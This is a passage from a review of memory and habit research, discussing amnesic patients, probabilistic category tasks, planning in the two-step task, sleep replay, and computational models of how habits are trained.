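The singleton strategy suggests another possible explanation for the 1994 result. In the 1990s version of the task, single cards appeared on nearly half of the scored trials, so someone using the strategy could have scored about 75 per cent. Someone who knew only what the two strong cards meant when they appeared alone, and guessed on all other trials, would have scored about 65 per cent, as the amnesic patients did. The patients may not have done this, but an average of 65 per cent is much too low to show that they had learned the weights of all four cards.

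### Patients with damage to the hippocampus

The eight amnesic patients of 1994 were a mixed group. Scans had confirmed hippocampal damage in only three. Of the others, two had Korsakoff's disease, one had damage to the thalamus, one had no visible damage, and one declined a scan. In *Impaired probabilistic category learning in hypoxic subjects with hippocampal damage* (2004), Hopkins, Myers and colleagues therefore tested nine people whose brains had been short of oxygen, for instance after cardiac arrest or carbon monoxide poisoning. On scans, their damage appeared limited to the hippocampus, though such scans can miss diffuse damage.

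Seven patients did the weather task, with the 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent cards, for 200 trials. They averaged 61.6 per cent correct, against 83.8 per cent for seven controls. Six months later, eight patients did a version with the same probabilities in which participants play a worker in an ice cream shop and guess whether each customer wants vanilla or chocolate. Each customer is a Mr Potato Head toy with some mixture of hat, moustache, glasses and bow tie, and a right guess earns a tip. The patients averaged 59.8 per cent correct and the controls 76.8 per cent.

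In the ice cream task, the patients were already behind the controls in the first 50 trials. In the weather task, the early difference fell just short of statistical significance because one control started below 50 per cent. Most patients appeared to use the singleton strategy, whereas the controls appeared to use the full range of strategies.

Hopkins's patients did about as well as the amnesic patients of 1994, so the two studies differ mainly in how well the healthy controls did. Knowlton's participants were over 63 on average and Hopkins's were around 40, and Hopkins and colleagues mention pilot work in which healthy older people did worse at the task. Knowlton's controls may have matched the patients early on because they also learned slowly. The less predictable cards could have had the same effect by slowing everyone's learning. Hopkins's controls also had four more years of education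 than the patients, but education did not predict the scores.

Hopkins and colleagues could not tell whether their patients had failed to find better strategies or had found them and then lost them. In *Strategies in probabilistic categorization*, Meeter, Myers and colleagues (2006) reanalysed the data using 14 strategies and a method for detecting the trial on which a person switched. The patients began much like the controls, and the groups separated at around trial 40. Controls then moved gradually towards better strategies, while patients were as likely to go back to a worse one as to move to a better one. Meeter and colleagues thought the patients could not keep track of which strategies they had tried and how well each had worked.

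If that is right, healthy people did better because they deliberately tried ideas, remembered how each one went, and kept or dropped it. Declarative memory would then be important for getting good at this task. This would not show that a habit had copied the result of that deliberation, because a person who is still using a remembered rule doesn't need a habit.

### Do people switch or drift?

A strategy analysis assumes that people use strategies. The main alternative estimates the weights a person seems to give the four cards over a moving window of recent trials. David Lagnado and colleagues used this method in 2006 and found that, on average, the weights moved gradually away from zero. They also asked people how much each card counted, and the answers resembled the weights in their choices, so people seemed to know what they had learned.

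In their 2007 paper, Meeter and colleagues tested both methods on 30 students, using each student's last 30 answers to predict the next one. Both methods got about 30 per cent of predictions wrong, counting a trial as half wrong when the strategy method made no prediction. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 across students. The two methods rarely predicted opposite answers, and when they did, students usually gave the answer the strategy method predicted.

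Individual students' weights often jumped at about the trial where the strategy method found a switch, and such jumps were more frequent than in a simulation of smooth learning. Meeter and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, since a learner whose weights changed at an uneven pace might produce jumps too. The smooth average curve can't settle it either, because if 30 people each discovered a rule suddenly but at different times, their average would rise as gradually as if everyone had learned in small steps.

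Strategy fitting is also less precise than it first seemed. In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) gave 22 young adults a version with sea animals and analyzed 20 who did better than chance. On average, each person's answers fit 6.5 strategies by Gluck's criterion of a score below 0.1. The singleton label given to Hopkins's patients is therefore weak evidence by itself, and someone who has learned little and answers randomly may also receive it.

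Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues looked at each card combination separately. Their participants were right 83 per cent of the time when a strong card appeared alone and 69 per cent when a weak one did. When both strong cards appeared with a weak one, they were right only 54 per cent of the time, no better than chance. If people were adding up weights and the strong cards cancelled out, the weak card should have helped them as much in that combination as it did alone. Most seem instead to have relied on the strong cards and used the weak ones only when no strong card was shown. However, each person had only eight trials with both strong cards and a weak one, and the score would also move towards chance if the two strong cards didn't quite cancel for a given person.

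### Forecasting while distracted

One experiment did interfere with deliberation in healthy people during learning. In *Modulation of competing memory systems by distraction*, Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack (2006) had people learn some of the material while doing a demanding second task, then tested them without feedback or distraction. They forecast as accurately on the material learned under distraction as on the rest, but knew less about it when questioned. Activity in the medial temporal lobe predicted performance on material learned with full attention, while activity in the striatum predicted performance on material learned under distraction.

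According to *Asking the right questions*, a 2025 review, the result is evidence against the idea that the two systems simply compete for the same resources, because then the second task should have drawn resources away from the striatum as well. It also fits badly with the idea that declarative memory is the striatum's teacher. The second task reduced what people could report, and so presumably disrupted the teacher, yet accuracy did not fall. A defender of the teacher idea could say that people still had enough attention to test a simple rule or two, and that the questions measured only what they later remembered of doing so.

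Price (2009) found the opposite in *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes*. A change to the task meant to disrupt explicit learning cut accuracy substantially and left fewer people with a correct strategy, while a change meant to disrupt implicit learning had no effect on either. Price concluded that the task is not an effective tool for studying nondeclarative learning. The two studies interfered with learning in different ways, and a strong enough distraction will prevent any learning, so neither result refutes the other. Someone would have to vary the difficulty of the second task in steps to see whether people's ability to report what they learned declines before their accuracy or at the same time.

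### One system with a slower learning rate

David Shanks and his colleagues at University College London doubt that there are two systems. In *Learning strategies in amnesia*, Speekenbrink, Channon and Shanks (2008) compared amnesic patients with controls by estimating, over the trials, how each person used the cards and how the cards actually related to the weather. The course of learning was indistinguishable in the two groups, which agrees with Knowlton. But the patients also had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked, which they should not have had if the two-system account were right.

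Their alternative is that one system does all the learning and amnesia lowers its learning rate. The rule for V shows how this could produce the 1994 curve. Suppose a healthy learner has a rate of 0.02, a patient has a rate of 0.01, and a perfectly reliable card pushes V towards 1. (The rates are invented, and the real cards are less reliable.) After five showings of the card, the values are 0.10 and 0.05, a difference too small to detect among a few people who are guessing. After 50 showings they are 0.64 and 0.39. The patients would thus seem to match the controls at first and fall behind later, even with only one learning system. A low rate would hurt their memory for events most, because they have to learn events from a single showing.

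This account's flexibility is a weakness. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (2012) points out that in complicated tasks, a learning rate that is too high can hurt performance as much as one that is too low. A patient's poor score therefore does not show whether the rate has risen or fallen. In the paper's experiment, people with amnesia learned quickly.

Parkinson's disease is a bigger problem for the single-system view. Weakening one system cannot produce both Parkinson's patients, who remember the session but can't forecast, and amnesic patients, who forecast but can't remember the session. Defenders of a single system have to add the assumption that Parkinson's disease damages something besides learning, such as the use of feedback or the ability to give up a rule. Shohamy's finding that these patients stick to one card makes this assumption reasonable.

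The conflict over what the patients knew may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked different things. The Huntington's study used the kind of questionnaire on which amnesic patients do badly, with eight multiple-choice questions about the cues and feedback, the screen layout and the testing procedure. A patient may well forget what the screen looked like and still be able to say that squares go with sun. He might even use the habit to answer. If seeing the squares makes him want to press the sun key, he can report that squares mean sun without remembering a single trial. E.P., by contrast, could not sort his objects when the usual pairs were broken up, which is a stricter test of whether a person knows what he has learned.

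The single-system account does not support the stored-deliberation view, although both deny that habits form independently of conscious knowledge. The two are incompatible because the stored-deliberation view requires a slow system that trains a separate fast one, and the single-system account allows only one store.

### What the task can still show

Many researchers still use the task to measure the health of the striatum in conditions from schizophrenia to Tourette syndrome. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues object that an overall score cannot measure this, because people reach the same score in different ways. The same objection applies to using the score as evidence about habits. Patients who score 65 per cent may have adjusted four weights by prediction error, learned two facts, or followed a good rule for as long as they could remember it.

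The task does exclude some teachers better than the object pairs did. The instructions don't explain what any card means. Patients complete the task in one sitting with breaks of under a minute, so sleep cannot have helped, as it might have helped E.P. and G.P., although replay in the pauses between trials remains possible. The task does not exclude short-term memory as a teacher. The average wait before a combination returns is too long for a patient to copy his last answer to it, but a given strong card appears on nearly half of the trials, in various combinations, and he could reuse the outcome that followed it a moment ago.

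None of these studies devalued the outcome, which is difficult in this task because both keys earn the same reward, a point for a correct answer. A player who stopped caring about points would have no reason to prefer either key. An experimenter could instead reward correct sun forecasts with chocolate and correct rain forecasts with crisps, let the person eat chocolate until they wanted no more, and then show the cards without feedback. A planner would then favour rain when unsure, while someone answering from habit would respond as before.

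The distraction experiment is the best evidence the task has provided, because it interfered with deliberation and measured the result with feedback switched off. After it, it is hard to maintain that people must work out and remember what the cards mean before a stored response can form, at least for a response this simple. Price's contrary result keeps it from being decisive. Repeating the experiment in patients would help, since a second task should do them less harm when they have already lost the memory it disrupts. Dropping the card combinations, which create most of the uncertainty about strategy, would also help. *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia* (Palombo, Patt and colleagues, 2021) did this by giving six patients a simple task of learning by trial and error which choices brought a reward.

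## 2013 to 2024: what help the amnesic patients still had

The amnesic patients could not remember earlier sessions, but they still had other possible sources of the right answer. An experimenter told them what to do, they could keep the last few seconds in mind, they could reason, and they slept between visits. If any of these supplied the right action, a patient could have stored the result of instruction or deliberation without remembering where it came from.

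### Instruction

Someone explained the mirror-drawing task to H.M. each time before he began. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer argued that this undermines the usual lesson of his case. They wrote that H.M. forgot he had used the instructions but may still have needed them.

Stanley and Krakauer argue that people exercise skills on purpose. Aristotle had observed that a skilled person can also make mistakes on purpose, like the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a clown who trips at just the right moment. To do something on purpose, a person has to know how to begin. An archer, for instance, knows that she can start by fitting an arrow to the bow. Stanley and Krakauer count this as knowledge of a fact, whether or not she can put it into words. Practice also makes movements smoother and less variable, an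 improvement they call motor acuity and compare to getting better at judging the angle of a line. In their view, H.M. gained acuity but never acquired a skill, because he needed the task explained each time, and a skilled tennis player does not need someone to explain the racket before every match.

Stanley and Krakauer drew support from a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, in which an amnesic patient known as D.A. used unfamiliar tools. Nobody could tell what the tools were for by looking at them. Practice improved D.A.'s movements from day to day, but only, they said, because the experimenters explained the tools again every day. Roy and Park took this to mean that knowledge about a tool depends on declarative memory while skill in moving it does not. Stanley and Krakauer replied that using a tool is as clear a case of skill as any, so skill must include knowledge about the tool.

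However, some patients did begin without instructions. H.M. reached for the handle of Shadmehr's robot, an episode that Krakauer himself had described in 2007, and E.P. and G.P. turned over the objects in front of them before anyone asked. Stanley and Krakauer could answer that these men had kept some knowledge they could not express. But if knowledge need not be reportable, then patients count as having it if and only if they can start the task, and the claim that skill needs knowledge is nearly true by definition. This answer also leaves open where the knowledge came from, which is the question at issue for the stored-deliberation view.

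D.A. may also have needed instruction because the practice lasted only days. E.P. practised for 18 weeks and began to turn the objects over unprompted only as the weeks passed.

The fact that H.M. got the same instructions every day doesn't rule out distillation as the explanation for his improvement, because a habit can keep strengthening while its teacher gives the same answer every time. But instructions can teach an action this way only if they contain it. The explanation of a new tool does, at least roughly, so D.A.'s smoother movements may have grown out of instructed ones. The mirror-drawing instructions gave H.M. only a goal, and nobody told E.P. and G.P. which objects were right, so instruction can't have taught them their choices.

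Mirror drawing is also puzzling. When a reach misses to the left, the motor system automatically shifts the next one to the right. In a mirror that reverses left and right, this correction makes the next miss bigger. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that the automatic process still corrects in the wrong direction after a few days of practice, and raises the question of how H.M. managed, presumably without conscious strategies. In the paper's own experiment, the automatic process slowly became better suited to the mirror, though people differed a lot. Perhaps H.M. reasoned his way around the mirror at each session. That alone would not explain why his errors kept falling from one day to the next, so something carried over, but what carried over may have begun as deliberate corrections.

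### A few seconds of memory

Short-term memory usually survives amnesia because it depends mainly on cortex outside the medial temporal lobe. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* describes short-term and long-term memory as less separate than researchers once believed, but confirms that hippocampal damage does not affect how many digits a person can repeat. The six amnesic patients whom Palombo and colleagues tested in 2021 averaged 99.5 on a working-memory scale where the population average is 100, and 62 on the matching scale for general memory.

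A patient could use short-term memory to teach himself. If someone shuffles E.P.'s eight pairs freely into a list of 40 trials, the current pair will have appeared in one of the last two trials about a fifth of the time. A patient who remembered the results of the last two trials could get these repeats right and, by guessing on the rest, score about 60 per cent from the first session. Each copied answer would also give his habit system a correct example. E.P. and G.P. began at 45 and 55 per cent, so they probably made little use of short-term memory at first, although 80 trials in total are too few to be sure.

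The 2021 experiment gives better evidence. On each trial a person saw one of four abstract patterns next to the number 10 and guessed whether the number hidden behind the pattern was larger or smaller than 10. Two patterns hid a larger number on 75 per cent of trials, and the other two hid a smaller one equally often. In a typical block of 48 trials, about four in ten showed a pattern that had appeared in one of the previous two trials. Copying that pattern's latest result would be right three times out of four, so a patient who did this and otherwise guessed would again score about 60 per cent. The six patients averaged 50.9 per cent in the first block, with little variation between them.

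The patterns had no obvious names, which made them hard to repeat silently, and each came back after about half a minute on average, with other patterns in between. Household objects are easier to keep in mind, so the result does not fully apply to E.P. and G.P. It does show that a patient with a normal working-memory score will not necessarily use working memory to copy his last answer.

### Feedback, at once or after a delay

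The memory of a rewarded choice can be a teacher in the sense used here, though the reward itself is not. How much a learner needs that memory may depend on when the feedback arrives. *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* explains that dopamine neurons fire in a burst about a tenth of a second after a reward, and that researchers think this burst strengthens the connections that produced the rewarded response. When feedback comes after a long delay, the burst is weaker, so the striatum has less to learn from and the learner depends more on remembering what she did.

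In 2013 Karin Foerde, Elizabeth Race, Mieke Verfaellie and Daphna Shohamy tested this on amnesic patients, who learned by trial and error which flower each of four butterflies preferred. The feedback was only usually reliable, as in the weather task. The patients learned as well as healthy people when feedback was immediate, but worse when it was delayed by several seconds. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* describes the opposite pattern in people with Parkinson's disease, who learned poorly from immediate feedback and normally from delayed feedback. In healthy people, the ventral striatum was more active with immediate feedback and the hippocampus with delayed feedback.

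Learning from immediate feedback and learning from delayed feedback aren't completely separate. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* points out that an electrical brain signal related to reward prediction errors appears with both. Even so, if losing declarative memory made no difference to the patients' learning from immediate feedback, it is hard to see how that memory could have taught them which flower to choose.

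Verfaellie's group in Boston then found a simple game at which patients failed even though the feedback came within half a second. In *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019) showed participants pictures of players in patterned jumpsuits and asked whether each player would win money. A winning player won three times out of four. In 30 healthy young adults, the hippocampus and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, were more active after correct answers than after wrong ones.

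Seven patients and 16 controls then tried to learn about six players over 144 trials. In the last block, all seven patients scored at or below chance, compared with three of the controls. With four players and 96 trials, one of the six patients who returned scored 83 per cent, but the other five again did no better than chance. Palombo and colleagues concluded that people need the hippocampus to learn the value of things by trial and error.

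In the jumpsuit game, a person who correctly said that a player would not win saw a grey rectangle and "$0.00". A system that learned only from reward would have weakened that correct answer. The 2021 experiment with hidden numbers removed this problem by showing a dollar bill and the words "You win!" after every correct guess. The money was imaginary in both games. The patients did badly again. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched what each pattern usually hid. In the final test, people saw two patterns side by side and chose, without feedback, which one went with larger numbers.

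| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 patients | 50.9 | 52.9 | 63.3 | 52.8 |
| 14 controls | 54.7 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 83.3 |

The controls may simply have remembered the patterns. Palombo and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, because they fitted the rule for V to each person's choices and found that the patients had a lower learning rate from the first block (median 0.02, against 0.05 for the controls). But the patients' learning rates in that block mean little, because the patients were guessing. The fitted rule explained only 8 per cent more of the variation in their answers than a flat line at 50 per cent. The two groups' first-block scores also did not differ reliably.

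Slow habit learning explains the patients' scores at least as well. They gained about 12 percentage points after seeing each pattern 36 times, which is about as fast as E.P. and G.P. learned their pairs. Five of the six did worse in the final test, which showed two patterns side by side, than in the last block, which showed a pattern beside the number 10. This looks similar to E.P.'s failure when the experimenters rearranged his objects. With six patients, though, the difference between the groups in this drop could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

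Delay may also have contributed. In the hidden-number game the computer framed the person's choice for three seconds before it revealed the number, and Foerde's patients had trouble with delays of a few seconds. Delay cannot explain the results with the jumpsuits.

### The two-step task

Planning is the most important teacher in the stored-deliberation view. To measure how much people plan, many researchers use a game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011. In the version with spaceships, a person chooses one of two ships. Ship A flies to the purple planet 70 per cent of the time and to the red planet 30 per cent of the time, and ship B does the reverse. On the planet, the person chooses one of two aliens, which may or may not give a reward. Each alien's chance of giving a reward changes slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

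A planner calculates each ship's value from the planets it reaches. If the better purple alien gives a reward 30 per cent of the time and the better red alien 60 per cent, ship A has a value of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39 and ship B has a value of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51, so the planner takes ship B. A model-free learner ignores the planets and raises a ship's stored value whenever a reward follows. The two differ most clearly after a rare flight.

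| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, reward | same ship | same ship |
| Rare planet, reward | same ship | other ship |
| Usual planet, no reward | other ship | other ship |
| Rare planet, no reward | other ship | same ship |

Suppose a person takes ship A, lands unexpectedly on the red planet and gets a reward. A planner will next take ship B, because it usually goes to the red planet, whereas a model-free learner will take ship A again. Most healthy people do some of each.

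In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) gave 200 trials of this game to 19 people with epilepsy and 19 healthy controls of similar age and IQ. To treat the seizures, surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe from each patient, including on average 63 per cent of the hippocampus in right-sided operations and 54 per cent in left-sided ones. The controls showed a fairly even mixture of planning and model-free choice. The patients relied less on planning, relative to model-free choice, than the controls did (p = 0.043). They earned about as many rewards as the controls because luck matters more than strategy in this game.

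That comparison considered only how one trial affected the next. The researchers also fitted a learning model that used each person's whole history of rewards, and it showed the same shift away from planning (p = 0.036). In this model, the patients' model-free learning was stronger than the controls' (p = 0.043).

If the planner trains the model-free system, people who plan less should have weaker model-free learning, or at best equal. In the fitted model, their model-free learning is stronger, and Packard's rats likewise learned to go to the light faster after damage to the fornix. This suggests that the two systems compete. But the result in people only just reaches statistical significance, and a preference that builds up over 200 trials and can reverse within a few is not a habit.

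Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who plan from a mistaken idea of how this game works can appear to be model-free learners. They simulated learners who planned this way, for instance believing that one of the options was unlucky, and the standard analysis classified them as partly model-free. When they gave people a story that explained every step, including why a journey sometimes went astray, the choices looked almost entirely model-based. Vikbladh's patients might also have been planning, but with a vaguer or less accurate idea of which ship went where, perhaps because they remembered the instructions poorly. That would also look like a shift towards model-free learning.

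The surgery also removed tissue outside the hippocampus, such as the amygdala and nearby cortex, and years of epilepsy may have damaged the rest of the brain, so the results can't be attributed to the hippocampus alone. Among patients with surgery on the right, those who had lost more of the hippocampus planned less, even after accounting for the overall size of the removal (p = 0.005). There was no such relationship among patients with surgery on the left. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they planned when compared directly, and Vikbladh and colleagues call any link to one particular structure tentative.

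### A damaged hippocampus is not an absent planner

Hippocampal damage makes it hard to learn and remember what leads to what, but planning also requires other abilities. The results of Vikbladh and colleagues' second task fit this. People had to remember where objects lay in a virtual arena, and the healthy people who relied more on the arena's walls to find the objects also planned more in the spaceship game. The relationship was weaker in the patients. The hippocampus may supply something like a map, which other regions then use to make choices.

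Someone without a good cognitive map can still reason, as H.M. did in the card-sorting task. Rats with hippocampal damage still press a lever less for a food they no longer want. H.M. also deliberated when he chose the object he thought more useful, but the facts he used had nothing to do with where the experimenters had put the dimes.

Whether such a person can act as his own teacher therefore depends on what the task requires him to know. General knowledge helps with the mirror task, because anyone can work out that the hand has to go the opposite way, but it does not help with the object pairs. E.P. could remember what had happened with a pair for about a minute at most.

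To study habit learning without a planner, researchers would need people who can't weigh consequences at all. Killcross and Coutureau came close to producing this in rats by damaging the prelimbic cortex. In people, the nearest cases are the patients with frontal lobe damage who learned the weather task in 1996, but frontal damage varies a great deal and rarely abolishes planning.

### Finger sequences, rest and sleep

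A patient could also learn between sessions if his brain reactivated the day's practice while he rested or slept. Schapiro and colleagues looked for this in 2019 with a typing task. People repeatedly typed a sequence such as 4-1-3-2-4 with the left hand, as quickly and accurately as they could, for 30 seconds and then rested for 30 seconds. They did 12 rounds and came back the next day.

Eight amnesic patients enrolled, but four typed too few correct sequences for the researchers to use their data. Two of those four also had damage to the basal ganglia and showed no sign of learning. The other four patients learned as much on the first day as ten controls did. People usually type such a sequence faster after a night's sleep, but these patients did not.

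In 2024, Mylonas, Schapiro and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Maintenance of Procedural Motor Memory across Brief Rest Periods Requires the Hippocampus*, separating the gains made while typing from the changes over the 30-second breaks. The figures are average changes per round, in key presses per second.

| Group | While typing | Over the break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patients | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.12 |
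| 10 controls | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.11 |

The patients typed more slowly after each break than before it, then regained the lost speed once they resumed typing. This pattern differed between the groups (p = 0.03) and appeared again the next day, but the patients' slowing over the breaks was not quite significant by itself (p = 0.058). Because the speed came back so quickly, Mylonas and colleagues think the patients had trouble retrieving the memory, not that they had forgotten it. The patients also took longer to press the first key after each break (1.26 seconds, compared with 0.71 for the controls).

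Going by their ages, diagnoses and test scores, these four patients were also among the people who failed to learn which players win money. The overlap strengthens the contrast between the tasks, because the same people learned one at the normal rate and could not learn the other. It also means much of the evidence from these years comes from a few people in Boston.

The typing task cannot show whether a habit can form without a teacher, though, because the patients could copy every correct key press. The sequence stayed on the screen throughout, and on a card beside the keypad, so that they would not forget it. The task does show that learning on the first day does not need the hippocampus, or any replay that depends on it.

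Replay does not always depend on the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into five holes in a fixed order, which took nearly 2,000 trials on average. Neurons in the outer part of the dorsal striatum fired in characteristic sequences during the task, and the same sequences recurred while the mice slept, often several times faster. The researchers then destroyed the hippocampus on both sides in seven other mice. These mice learned as quickly as controls, and the striatum still replayed the sequences in the three whose sleep was recorded.

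Activity in the striatum after practice also mattered for learning. When the researchers blocked a receptor there that neurons need to strengthen their connections, mice early in training did worse at the task the next day. As far as anyone knows, E.P. and G.P. had an intact striatum, so they too may have kept learning on the nights between their visits, despite their amnesia.

Losing the hippocampus did not slow learning over many days in mice, but it seems to have deprived Schapiro's patients of the gain from sleep. One possible reason is that the patients and controls were trying to learn the sequence. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* notes that sleep may improve finger tapping only when people learn the sequence intentionally. If so, the hippocampus might help by keeping conscious knowledge of the sequence. Other researchers think it plays a more direct role. *Neural substrates related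 to memory consolidation of learning multiple motor sequences* describes evidence that bursts of hippocampal activity during sleep coincide with slow waves in the motor cortex, and that this coupling strengthens motor memories. Four patients are too few to decide between these explanations.

Replay in the striatum would support the stored-deliberation view only if it involved some planning, as it does in the Dyna scheme. The mice mostly replayed parts of the sequence in the order they had performed them, which is more like extra practice. They occasionally replayed combinations that were rare in their behaviour, as a planner simulating actions might, but no one has shown that they compared the results of different actions.

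### Which teachers amnesia excludes

The help amnesic patients still had differed from task to task. The table lists each candidate teacher. Under planning, it includes only plans based on facts from earlier sessions.

| Task | Instruction | Short-term memory | Planning from earlier sessions | Offline replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror drawing | gave the goal, not the movements | possible within a session | excluded | possible |
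| Object pairs | excluded | possible, probably weak | excluded, unless the men knew more than they could show | possible |
| Weather forecasting | excluded | possible | irrelevant, as there was one session | possible only in short pauses |
| Finger sequences | supplied every key press | not needed | not needed | hippocampal replay excluded on the first day |

Mirror drawing is weaker evidence against the stored-deliberation view than the object pairs. H.M. could have worked out how to handle the mirror at each session, and some of what carried over may have started as deliberate movements. In the object-pair task, E.P. and G.P. could not have worked out the right object by reasoning alone.

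Short-term memory and replay, the teachers that amnesia leaves in place for the object pairs, can also add little. They can repeat the information that the sponge was correct but cannot discover it. A defender of the stored-deliberation view could argue that choosing the sponge because it was right a minute ago is a small act of deliberation, and that a thousand such acts made the habit. An experimenter could test this by having a patient count backwards aloud between trials, which would stop him keeping the last result in mind. If he still learned as fast as E.P., those small acts of deliberation did not train the habit.

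## 2016 to 2026: theories of what trains a habit

When an amnesic patient picks the sponge because it was right a minute ago, his habit system could learn from the reward that follows, from the memory that led him to the sponge, or just from the choice itself. Theorists have built models of habit on each of these. In all of them, a stored strength moves part of the way towards a target after every trial, but the target differs between models.

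A single slip would distinguish the theories. Suppose a person has two keys, each with a stored strength of 0.5, and her learning rate is 0.1. She works out that the right-hand key is better but presses the left-hand key by mistake, and it gives no reward.

| Account | Target | Left key afterwards | Right key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | the reward received | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Caching | the planner's choice | 0.45 | 0.55 |
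| Value-free | the action performed | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Experimenters can rarely catch such a slip and measure its effect, so most of the evidence is less direct.

### Training by reward

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan published the standard version of the parallel account in 2005. In their theory a model-based controller in the prefrontal cortex and a model-free one in the dorsolateral striatum learn side by side from the same experience, and reward trains the model-free one without help from the planner. The model-free rule extends the rule for V to actions whose reward comes a step or two later:

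Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, and r is any immediate reward. Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation, or zero if the trial ends there.

After pressing a lever, a rat must still go to the tray to eat. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a pellet worth 1, going to the tray gains a value of 0.10 on the first trial, but pressing gains nothing because the tray was worth nothing when the rat pressed. The value of pressing rises to 0.01 on the second trial and 0.028 on the third, by which time going to the tray has reached 0.271. A planner needs to notice only once that pressing puts a pellet in the tray.

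In the theory, the brain follows whichever controller has the less uncertain values. Planning controls behaviour early in training because the stored values are unreliable until experience improves them. Planning far ahead always involves some approximation, so after enough practice the stored values become more reliable and the habit takes over. A rat then keeps pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it, because nothing has happened at the lever to lower the stored value of pressing.

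If reward trains the habit directly, rats with prelimbic damage should learn to press at about the normal speed, and they did. The account fits healthy people less well, because researchers have struggled to find a slowly built store of reward values in them.

### Training by planning

In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) contrast the parallel account with one in which people first acquire deliberate strategies, then compress or cache them. Their program implements this second account, the stored-deliberation view. Active inference is a theory that treats choosing as a kind of inference. The agent scores each plan by how well its expected results match the agent's preferences and how much uncertainty it would remove, then picks a plan with a good score. Karl Friston and colleagues had shown in 2016 that such an agent could acquire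 habits by learning from its own planned behaviour.

Maisto and his co-authors gave the agent a store of plan probabilities. Let P be the stored probability of a plan in a given state, and π̂ the probability that fresh planning has just assigned to it. Then

P ← P + w(π̂ − P),

where w is larger the more confident the agent is that it really is in that state. This is the distillation rule with a learning rate that depends on confidence. Before each trial the agent checks whether any stored plan has a probability above 0.9. If one does, the agent carries it out without planning. Otherwise it plans in full and updates the store.

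The agent was a simulated rat in a maze with two successive forks. Only one of the 17 possible routes led to food, and it did so 95 per cent of the time. This route passed the threshold around the fifth trial, and the computing time per trial fell. After trial 20 the programmers moved the food. The simulated rat kept going to the old place for a few trials because it had not yet detected the change. As the failures accumulated, its confidence fell and it started planning again. It had formed a new habit by about trial 30.

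The repeated errors look like habit, and the agent recovers like a driver who starts paying attention when the brake pedal makes a strange noise. The simulation also shows that the stored plans remain valid only while the agent's preferences and the layout of the world stay the same. An agent that no longer wanted the food but had noticed no change in the maze would still run to it, just as Adams's rats still pressed the lever after 500 rewards.

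However, the store learns only when the planner runs, so an agent that could not plan would never fill it, and one that planned badly would fill it with bad plans. The rats with prelimbic damage are therefore evidence against the theory as an account of every habit. Maisto and his colleagues compared their schemes with one another and not with animal data, so their results show that caching saves work but leave open whether brains cache plans.

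In some theories, both planning and reward train habits. *Habits and goals in synergy* describes a program whose planner searches among the actions that habit makes available. A penalty for differences between the program's habitual and planned intentions pulls each towards the other, while reward trains the network that turns intentions into movements. It would be hard to say how much planning and reward each contribute to a habit in such a system.

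### Training by repetition

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits contain no values at all. Their habit system keeps a strength for every action in every situation. After each choice,

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[A − H(s, a)],

where A is 1 for the action just performed and 0 for the others. The reward does not appear in the rule. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its habits predicted that it would do it. It is large when an action is out of character and shrinks towards zero as the action becomes routine.

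The rule explains why habits persist after devaluation. Reward never strengthened them, so they do not weaken when the reward loses its appeal. Miller and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why rats on ratio schedules press faster but stay goal-directed. In their model, the goal-directed system has more influence when pressing and food are closely linked, as they are on a ratio schedule, so a strong habit can exist without showing in behaviour.

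A repetition rule cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. If a beginner chooses between two keys at random, each press strengthens the key she pressed, so neither gains more than the other except by luck. Something else has to make her press the better key more often before repetition can turn that into a habit.

This partly revives the claim that habits are stored deliberation. If a planner repeatedly picks the better key, the habit system learns from those choices and ends up with the planner's policy, although its learning rule never refers to the planner. A commuter who chose the tram by studying a map would acquire the tram habit this way. The result differs from true distillation only when the performed action is not the one the planner chose, as when a finger slips.

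The value-free account implies that every useful habit had a source outside the habit system, but that source need not be the person's own deliberation. It could be a reward-trained system like the one in the parallel account, a parent's instruction, or an accident of layout, such as a light switch that happens to be on the left.

### A dopamine signal for actions

For some years the action prediction error was only a term in a model. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for it in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. Water was available on one side if the tones were mostly low, and on the other if they were mostly high.

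The tail of the striatum, the region at its back, receives signals from the auditory cortex. Eleven mice that had this region destroyed before training learned more slowly than 10 controls and levelled off at a lower score. Destroying only the region's dopamine supply had the same effect. The mice without the region moved from port to port as quickly as the others, so slower movement did not explain their slower learning.

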